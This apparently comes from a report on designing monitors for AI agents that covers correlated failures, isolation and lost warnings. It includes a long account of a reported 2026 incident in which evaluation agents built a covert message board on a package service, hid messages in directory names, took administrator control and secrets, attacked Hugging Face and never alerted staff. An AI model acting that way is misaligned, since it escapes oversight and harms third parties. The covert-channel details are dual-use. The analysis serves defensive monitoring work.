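Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause weakens redundancy. It divides each component's failures into independent failures and those with a shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group.

Suppose each of two monitors misses a problem with probability q, and a fraction b of the misses has a shared cause. The probability that both miss it is

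bq + ((1 − b)q)².

If two monitors each miss 10% of problems (q = 0.1) and their misses have no shared causes, both miss the same problem 1% of the time. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, this rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08² ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%. The table shows how many problems out of 10,000 all the monitors miss.

| Share of misses with a shared cause (b) | Two monitors, each missing 10% | Three monitors, each missing 10% | Two monitors, each missing 1% |
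|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 59 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 264 | 205 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 501 | 50 |

When b is 0.2, a third monitor reduces the misses from 264 to 205, but adding more monitors can't bring them below 200. Shared causes also increase misses by a larger factor when the monitors are better. With the same b, two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of problems let through 2.6 times as many as independent ones would, while two that each miss 1 per cent let through 21 times as many.

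The model underestimates how much a third monitor helps when it differs from the other two, because a fault that disables those two may leave the third working. More detailed models estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together, but they need more data.

Even b is hard to measure. Suppose a company tests two monitors on 200 known problems. Each monitor misses 20, including five that both miss. If their misses were independent, they would share two on average, and five or more about one time in thirty. This result suggests a shared cause, with b a little under 0.2, but the true value of b could be much lower or higher.

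### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed protecting software the same way as hardware. Several teams would write the same program separately, the computer would run all the versions, and a majority vote would decide the output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly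 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times. Programs from different universities also failed together, so students having the same teachers does not fully explain the coincidences.

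Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, so that separate programmers make mistakes in the same places.

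Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs had lower failure rates than those the critics had published for their own experiments. They add that the critics counted only identical faults, although different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

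Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, because the critics did not test for it. But the critics' method could still be worth using. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, so voting cut the failure rate to about a seventeenth. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut it to about one in a million inputs, some 40 times lower still.

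*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a useful gain but much smaller than the students' programs achieved.

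Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. There were only 429 such inputs overall, so at least 416 of them caused shared failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two monitors that work from the same vague list of forbidden actions could also fail together, even if different companies built them.

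No practical experiment can prove that failures are independent at the reliability aircraft need. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument for software in general. The FAA limits critical aircraft systems to one failure in a billion hours, and checking that limit by running a single copy would take more than 100,000 years. Monitors of AI agents miss problems far more often, so a company can at least measure whether its monitors miss the same ones.

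### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which is one reason they might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

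A correlation of 0 between two models' errors means that one model's mistakes do not help to predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they go wrong on exactly the same items. If n judges have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

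Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct and chose many items on which people disagreed. But the judges were also equivalent to only about two independent ones on a task with clearer answers, where the panel was right 92.7 per cent of the time. Other panels gave similar results. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shops.

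Models can look even more alike when they make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation probably comes from events that nobody could have predicted, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Studies disagree on whether a panel beats its best member. Fifteen models voting on Colombian law were right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Kohli also found that the best judge matched or beat the panel, but in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge. A vote helps less when one judge is much better than the rest, because the others can outvote it. But choosing the best judge requires a set of cases with known answers.

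For monitors, majority accuracy is usually the wrong measure, because a company can investigate when any one of them raises a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. What matters is how often every monitor misses the same problem. If two monitors each miss a fraction q of problems and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If each monitor misses 10 per cent of problems (q = 0.1) and their misses have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, 4.5 per cent of problems get past both. This corresponds to a b of about 0.4 in the beta-factor model. The second monitor still catches more than half of what the first one misses. But Kohli's judges compared sentences, and the correlation could be higher or lower for monitors that read agents' commands.

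In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts, about 15 per cent of testers had refused the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent had refused those it missed. Commands that the classifier missed were therefore more likely to get past people too, perhaps because they looked more like ordinary work. Even monitors as different as a person and a model do not miss problems independently.

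### What to vary between monitors

Rewording the prompt is the easiest change and seems to help the least. In Kohli's tests, new wording, a different order of answers and more random output all left the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Giving each monitor a different job may help more. Naming the error to look for helped in Xu's experiment, so one monitor could look for leaked data while another checks whether the user approved each action.

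Using another developer's model helps more, but how much is uncertain. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of problems, both would miss 5.8 per cent of problems if they came from the same family and 4.1 per cent if they came from different ones. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

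Giving monitors different input data can help where using a different model cannot. If the library agent's log reports only that the tests pass, every monitor that reads the log will miss the double charge, no matter who built it. A simple program that reads the payment company's records could find it. Kohli gave all nine judges the same text, so did not test whether different data helps. The argument that it does relies mainly on examples like Buncefield, where the switch had a separate sensor that would have detected the rising petrol if the switch had been working.

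A shared server can also stop the warnings from several monitors at once. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of problems independently, so that both miss 1 per cent. If both send their warnings through a server that is down 1 per cent of the time, the share of problems without a warning doubles to 2 per cent. If each has its own server and the servers fail independently, the share rises only to 1.2 per cent. The servers should not share a password, a power supply or an automatic update, because one fault could then stop both. Such failures are also easy to overlook. An Ohio power company's alarm software failed unnoticed before the 2003 blackout.

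Every difference between two monitors adds work, because someone has to maintain two models, two data sources and two routes. Buncefield shows the risk of avoiding that work by giving both systems to one contractor without checking the result. A company with few staff may do better with two monitors it understands than with four that nobody tests.

### A weaker monitor of a different kind

One objection to using diverse monitors is that the best one available is often much better than the rest, so adding a weaker one might catch few extra problems and fill the review queue with false alarms.

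Suppose a company's main monitor misses 10 of every 100 problems. A similar model from the same family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.53 with the main monitor's, would catch about four of those ten. A weaker monitor that misses 40 of every 100 problems, but independently of the main monitor, would catch six. So overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one to add. But the problems the main monitor misses are often hard for other monitors too, and if the weaker monitor catches only three of the ten, the similar model is the better choice.

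False alarms strengthen the objection. Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 harmless actions and cause 10 problems a day. The main monitor misses one of the ten problems, so the weaker monitor adds an average of 0.6 real warnings a day. If it flags 3 per cent of the harmless actions, it also adds 300 false alarms. If reviewers can check only 50 of these extra warnings a day and choose them at random, they would find 0.1 extra problems a day. If the similar model flags only 0.5 per cent of harmless actions, it adds about 50 false alarms, and the reviewers would find about 0.4 extra problems a day.

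Requiring the main monitor and the weaker one to agree before anyone gets a warning would remove most false alarms, but they would then catch only 54 problems in 100, compared with 90 for the main monitor alone. It is better to let the weaker monitor warn by itself about a narrow class of problems that it identifies well. Xu's 20-line program, which recognised only leaks of the wrong type of data, would be a very poor general monitor but a good addition to a strong one.

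A company should compare candidates for a second monitor by testing them on problems that its main monitor has missed. This requires a large set of known problems. A set of 300 would contain about 30 that the main monitor misses, and a candidate that catches 60 per cent of those would often be hard to distinguish from one that catches 42 per cent. False alarms are much easier to measure, because a day of ordinary work includes thousands of harmless actions. If the candidates catch similar numbers of missed problems, the company can choose the one that takes less of its reviewers' time.

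## Separating agents and monitors, and what separation costs

Many remedies for interference isolate components, so that one can affect another only through permitted channels. Examples include a separate log for the online shop's noisy test agent, bus guardians and quotas. But isolation can also keep components from getting information they need. Before deciding how much to isolate its components, a company has to know what the separation guarantees, and there are two exact definitions to choose from.

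### Two definitions of isolation

The first comes from computer security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if removing everything the first group did leaves what the second group sees unchanged. Let w be a sequence of actions by all users, purge(G, w) the same sequence without the actions of group G, and view(v, w) what user v sees afterwards. Then G does not interfere with group H if

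view(v, w) = view(v, purge(G, w))

for every user v in H and every possible sequence w.

In the shop, suppose the test agent writes 500 entries to a shared queue before the scanner writes its password warning. The warning is 501st in the queue but would have been first without the test agent's actions, so the test agent interferes. If the scanner has its own queue, anyone reading that queue sees the same thing whether or not the test agent acts.

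Noninterference is much stricter than the definition of interference used so far, which concerns only whether a real problem would have had a timely response. Noninterference covers everything the second group sees, in every possible sequence. Although a single test can disprove it, a proof has to be based on the design of the whole system, because no number of successful tests is enough.

It is also too strict to apply everywhere. The scanner has to read the files the feature agent writes, so the feature agent must be able to affect what the scanner reads. And if the scanner's warning halts the library agent, the feature agent has affected the library agent too. Later versions of the theory, by John Rushby and others, allow one group to affect another only through an approved intermediary.

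The second definition comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Under the standard, freedom from interference means that no failure can spread from one element to another and breach a safety requirement. The standard groups the faults that can spread between programs into three classes.

| Class | Typical faults | Example in the shop |
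|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | One program blocks another or uses its processor time | The test agent keeps the scanner from running before the release |
| Memory | One program overwrites another's data | An agent erases the scanner's list of files to check |
| Exchange of information | A message is lost, late, repeated, corrupted or from a false sender | The log server drops the password warning |

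An effect can be allowed under either definition and ruled out under the other. If the test agent delays the password warning by five milliseconds, the delay breaches no safety requirement, so it is allowed under the car standard. It still violates noninterference if what the engineer sees includes the time of arrival. If what the engineer sees includes only the text, a complete warning that arrives an hour after the release satisfies noninterference but fails the car standard.

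Freedom from interference is the better goal for the shop, because a safety requirement can include the 17:00 deadline. But it protects only written requirements, and none of its three classes of interference covers an engineer with too much to read. It also doesn't cover common-cause failures, such as the expired key that stopped both of the shop's monitors. ISO 26262 uses "independence" only for elements that are free of both cascading and common-cause failures.

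Noninterference is more useful for finding channels that nobody has thought of. An engineer can repeat a test run without one agent's actions and compare what the other agents see. Any difference reveals a channel, even if no requirement mentions it.

### Fixed time slots in aircraft computers

Aircraft designers often run several programs on one processor to save weight and power. ARINC 653, an industry standard for such computers, separates the programs by giving each a partition with its own memory and share of processor time. The hardware blocks a program from writing to another partition's memory.

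The processor repeats a fixed schedule. In a 100 ms cycle, the shop might give the scanner 20 ms, the model monitor 30 ms and the test agent 50 ms. A test agent stuck in an endless loop would use up only its own 50 ms, so the scanner would still run in every cycle.

The protection adds delay and reduces usable processor capacity. If an agent saves a file just after the scanner's slot ends, the scanner cannot scan it for 80 ms, even if the processor is idle. If the scanner needs its slot in only one cycle out of ten, 18 per cent of the processor's time goes to waste.

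Partitions exchange messages through ports that designers set up in advance. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits a measurement such as airspeed. A queuing port keeps several messages in order. In a sampling port, a later message such as "scan complete" could overwrite a warning before anyone read it, so warnings need a queuing port.

Partitions on a multicore processor can also slow one another down, because programs running at the same time may share a memory connection. Aviation regulators call these shared paths interference channels, and manufacturers have to identify them.

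Fixed time slots would suit the shop's scanner and log server better than its agents, because a model's reply can take minutes and may come from another company's servers, whose schedule the shop does not control.

### Protection and control in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has a control system, which keeps the reactor running normally, and a protection system, which shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. General Design Criterion 24, one of the US regulations for nuclear plants, requires the two to be separate, but not completely.

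When a reactor's control and protection systems share a sensor, one fault can both cause a problem and hide it. If a shared pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure, and the protection system doesn't shut the reactor down because the reading is still low.

Criterion 24 lets the control and protection systems share a component if the protection system would still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after that component failed or was taken out of service. For example, a protection system might have four pressure sensors, one of them shared with the control system, and shut the reactor down when any two read high. If the shared sensor fails, three remain, and the system can still act if one more fails. If the system had only three sensors, the same two failures would leave one, which could not trigger a shutdown by itself.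 The criterion also limits connections between the systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

A company could apply the same test to its AI monitors by asking, for each component they share with agents, whether the remaining monitors could still do their job if that component failed. A shared log would pass if severe warnings could also reach the engineer by another route.

### The argument for complete isolation

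A company might hope to avoid such analysis by having its components share nothing. One component can interfere with another's warning only through something they both use, such as a disk, a connection or a reader.

The argument that isolation makes the company safer assumes that the company knows every channel between the components, that the components can work without sharing anything, and that a warning from one compartment is enough for someone to act on. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tests all three assumptions.

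In its technical report on the incident (August 2026), OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agents had to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a package service, Artifactory, which fetched packages and kept copies of them. Many agents used the same credential to reach it.

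On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the package service asking for it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write to the service, so they did not need a security flaw to build the board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not post on the board.

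### A known service that was also an unknown channel

OpenAI knew about the package service, but its controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and poor records of what a model did on the network. OpenAI does not list messages between agents among the risks.

A noninterference test would have exposed the channel before any agent wrote a note. The service kept everyone's packages in one store, and as Wijk and colleagues point out, agents could see what others had installed. Removing one agent's downloads would therefore have changed what another agent saw.

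Closing the channel was harder than finding it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages, and removed the shared credential from new work. On 8 July, agents began writing messages in directory names, which required only permission to install packages. They also communicated through other features of the service and outside websites.

The agents needed packages, but not a store they could all change. OpenAI could have given each agent a private copy. If the packages took up 2 gigabytes, a thousand agents would need 2,000 gigabytes. A single read-only collection would need only 2 gigabytes and would also satisfy noninterference, because nothing an agent did could alter it, but agents could not get a package that staff had left out.

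Leaving things out of an agent's environment also carries risks, since the first notes came from agents that lacked a file their task required. The July agents had a similar problem with ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks used in the evaluation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents are probably less likely to try to get around their isolation when they can finish their work within it. A company should therefore remove impossible tasks where it can and give agents an accepted way to report that they are stuck.

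### What staff saw and who knew

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on at least four occasions.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Who knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team; OpenAI does not say whom it told | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which responders linked to the message board | Responders and on-call staff | The evaluation could continue |
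| 5 July | After the package service failed, signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Responders; the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the board | Take the service offline, rebuild it and restrict access; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Responders, then Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Stop the evaluation |

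In this case, a warning from one compartment was not enough. The team that saw the board in May and the responders of 27 June both had information that the leaders still lacked in July. With it, the leaders might have asked whether agents could still leave messages on the rebuilt service. The agents had a new board running within about two days.

The May observation, like the misjudged June alert, does not look like interference, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that another component kept the observation from the people who needed it. The package service's failure on 4 July is a clearer case, because the agents' heavy traffic made the service unavailable to everyone. That failure also led staff to discover how much control the agents had.

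On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. Investigators linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Neither company could be sure of the link until they combined their evidence.

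The monitors were not fully separate from the systems they watched. On 19 July, the agents reached a store of secrets that also held credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, which had already raised the alert that day. But an engineer applying Criterion 24 would not want a protection system's credentials stored with everything else.

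### Rules the agents made for themselves

The agents' board soon had the problems of any shared channel. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level messages had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent responded by creating a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently independently, and others copied the idea. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had involved mailboxes.

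The agents also made rules to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could own a shared file, and only the owner was supposed to write to it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. In one case described by Wijk and colleagues, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

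The rules were less effective when an agent was in a hurry. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. A veto is of little use if it expires before anyone has read the proposal. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote work in progress.

Anyone could also post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

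A few agents objected. One judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

None of them alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent found a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but it posted the warning on the message board. The sandbox didn't keep the agents apart, and it gave them no obvious way to reach staff. A direct line to staff might not have changed much, since so few agents thought of using one,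 but it would have been easy to provide.

### OpenAI's remedies and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate programs from the physical machine. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the wider cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. This last change is the most relevant because the agents communicated through a supporting service, not through a flaw in the sandbox.

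OpenAI's monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something of concern. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and a second 30-minute limit applies to the paged teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show in that time that the alert is false. CyberScoop described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report makes staff responsible for it. OpenAI is still working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded.

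The second limit changes what happens when staff are unsure. The alert of 27 June was correct, because the agents were probing the network. If it was severe enough to page someone, the new rule would have let the evaluation continue only with proof that it was a false alarm.

The rule might also have helped on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. Even if staff had used both 30-minute periods in full, the pause would have come at 13:03, before the agents took credentials from the secrets store at 14:43.

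But the rule interrupts a lot of work if monitors raise many alerts. If ten severe alerts arrive each day, and three take so long to clear that each causes a two-hour pause, the company loses six hours of work a day. Staff would then be under pressure to dismiss alerts as false too quickly.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but the company made it after learning what to look for. A page would have made no difference if staff had made the same decision as on 27 June.

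### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed events from 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all their transcripts dating from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the May observations, the 19 July alert, or OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. The account of what staff saw and decided therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

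The evidence about the agents is stronger. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, and agents had altered small parts of others.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This possibility matters most for claims that something did not happen, such as the finding that no agent alerted a person. Message counts are less doubtful because a program can check them.

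OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting to encourage other companies to allow such investigations influenced some of their judgements in drafting.

### Shared memory with rules for access

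Some agents need to share what they learn, so the company has to control the sharing instead of preventing it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory service called MemClaw. MemClaw records who wrote each entry, who may read it, when it was written and whether a later entry has replaced it.

An entry can appear in an agent's results only if the agent has permission to read entries with that entry's scope. A scope can be one agent, a fleet of agents or a tenant (a whole customer organisation). The service first finds entries related to a request, then removes those the agent may not read, accounts for newer entries, adds information about where each entry came from, and ranks the remaining entries.

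The researchers tested the running service and found two faults. The first was a gap in the access rule that let an agent read entries meant for other agents of the same customer by requesting them directly by identifier, although the service kept different customers apart. The operator fixed this during the study.

The second fault could hide a warning. A filter rejects new entries that are nearly the same as existing ones, and a slower program then looks for contradictions. The filter can therefore reject a contradictory entry before the slower program sees it. In the shop, "Payment library 4.0 is safe to release" and "Payment library 4.0 is not safe to release" differ by one word. If the filter treated the second as a duplicate, the warning would be lost even though both programs worked as designed. The shop could prevent this by running the contradiction check first or by exempting warnings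 from the duplicate filter.

Other results were better. The service correctly reconstructed all 50 four-step chains of entries derived from one another, although with only 50 chains tested, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The researchers also saw no entries leak between fleets during normal sharing. Several of the researchers work for Caura.ai, and the study did not compare the service with any others.

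Even a perfect access rule would not guarantee noninterference. Suppose a memory service picked the 20 entries closest to a request and only then removed the ones the agent could not read. If another team had written 20 closer entries that the agent could not read, the agent would get an empty list and miss a warning ranked 21st that it was allowed to read. No entry would have leaked, but the other team's entries would have changed what the agent saw. A service can avoid this by checking permissions before it picks the 20 entries.

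A newer entry should not always replace an older one either. If the library agent warns of a double charge and the test agent later writes that everything is fine, a rule that favours the latest entry would close the warning. The protected warning record described earlier would stay open until the engineer closed it.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers the field more broadly but gives less evidence about how well any design works. It divides an agent system by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and action, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. It classifies a failure by the boundary that fails first. By that rule, the message board was a failure between agent and tool. Its effects appeared between agents, but the failure began elsewhere, so a company that monitored only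 its official agent-to-agent messages would have missed it.

Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory, limiting privileges and monitoring the pattern of connections may stay effective longer than filtering prompts. Their survey deals mainly with attacks, but a filter that stops malicious messages could still let honest agents flood a queue.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling, correcting or giving it up. The OpenAI incident shows why cleaning up is hard. Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' messages, but the model that used the second board had been in training while the first one existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels, and no change to the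 service could remove that habit.

### When signals have to meet

Separate compartments can each hold evidence too weak to act on alone. Suppose a serious problem occurs on one day in a hundred, and three monitors each watch a different compartment. Each has a 60 per cent chance of detecting something odd on a day with a problem and a 10 per cent chance on any other day. One odd signal raises the probability of a problem from 1 to about 6 per cent, which may not justify stopping work. Two signals raise it to 27 per cent, and three to 69 per cent.

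An engineer who sees only one compartment never gets above 6 per cent. The same weakness appeared when groups of customer-service agents passed problems around in a circle, because each group's figures looked normal on their own. The calculation assumes that the monitors' false signals are independent, so the monitors need to be diverse as well as connected.

Combining signals from separate compartments requires a reader that can see all of them. The compartments do not need to see one another, so information can flow one way, from each compartment to the reader.

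### Logs that agents can write but not read

In the shop, each agent and monitor could send entries to its own log, but could not read any log or change an entry after sending it. A separate program would read all the logs, combine related entries and put the results in the engineer's queue. Deleting the test agent's entries would then change nothing the library agent could see, so agents and monitors could not use the logs to pass messages to each other. An agent also could not erase an earlier warning, whether by accident or to tidy up.

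If all the agents' logs share a disk, one agent can fill it and stop the others from writing. If the log server then reports that the disk is full, each agent also learns something about the others. Each log should have its own space limit, so that the server's reply to an agent depends only on what that agent has written. A program outside the agent's machine should also record the agent's commands, because an agent that controls its machine may be able to alter a record made there.

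For stronger protection, a company can use a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. The sender then gets no reply, so there is no way to confirm from its side that a warning arrived. Sending every warning twice reduces a loss rate of 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent if the losses are independent. Numbering the messages makes gaps detectable at the receiving end, unless the missing message is the last one. Regular test warnings can reveal that kind of loss.

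The program that combines the logs becomes something every warning depends on, like the shared server in the previous section, so severe warnings should also go directly from each monitor to the engineer.

One-way logs also prevent useful warnings from reaching other agents. For example, if the library agent reports the double charge, the feature agent will not see the report. An approved intermediary could pass the warning on, but this reopens a channel between the agents. The company can limit that channel by allowing the intermediary to send only a warning code and a component name. With 16 codes and 50 components, there are 800 possible messages, so each carries less than 10 bits. By comparison, a 200-character directory name drawn from an alphabet of 64 characters can carry 1,200 bits.

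A fixed list of codes cannot describe a problem nobody foresaw. When such a problem occurs, the intermediary can send the affected agents a general code to stop and wait, while the engineer reads the full warning in the log.

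## Finding out that warnings are being lost

The engineer can't tell from an empty review queue whether the online shop has no problems or its warnings have stopped arriving.

A lack of warnings is stronger evidence of a broken warning path when warnings are normally frequent. Suppose the path is broken 1 per cent of the time, usually for days on end, and a working path delivers at least one warning on nine days in ten. After one day without warnings, the chance that the path is broken is about 9 per cent. After three such days in a row, it is about 91 per cent. But if a working path delivers a warning on only one day in a hundred, the chance stays at about 1 per cent after a day without warnings. Monitors for rare, serious problems therefore need checks that don't depend on real warnings.

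### The alarm software that stopped before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. According to The Register (2004), the investigators' final report lists the silent failure of alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, among the direct causes. FirstEnergy's control room relied on these alarms to learn when a line had gone out of service.

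According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm program apparently stalled while handling one event, and new data piled up behind it until its buffers overflowed. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, but operators did not know that they needed to search many screens by hand to use it.

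| Time | Event | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nothing seemed wrong |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company phoned at 14:32, but the operator dismissed the report |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over | An automatic page went to IT staff, who did not tell the operators |
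| 14:54 | The backup server fails | The same |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails | No alarm sounded |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the first server | Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were working |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines fail | No alarm sounded |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff about the alarm problem | The operators now knew |

The backup server did not help because the stalled program moved to it intact. The restart did not help either. Its diagnostics confirmed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. As at OpenAI in 2026, different people had information that they needed to combine.

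MISO, the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, had a separate tool for spotting danger early. The tool normally ran automatically every five minutes, but an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but further trouble kept the tool from working fully until 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the grid.

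Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying less power than their ratings allowed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and explicitly not to events such as the alarm program's failure. But the first of the three lines failed 51 minutes after the last valid alarm, and the cascade began about an hour after that. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says the operators, unaware of the failed lines, took no action that might have contained the outage. If they had known that the alarms had failed, they could have used the time before the cascade to check the lines by hand.

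### Microsoft's missing security logs

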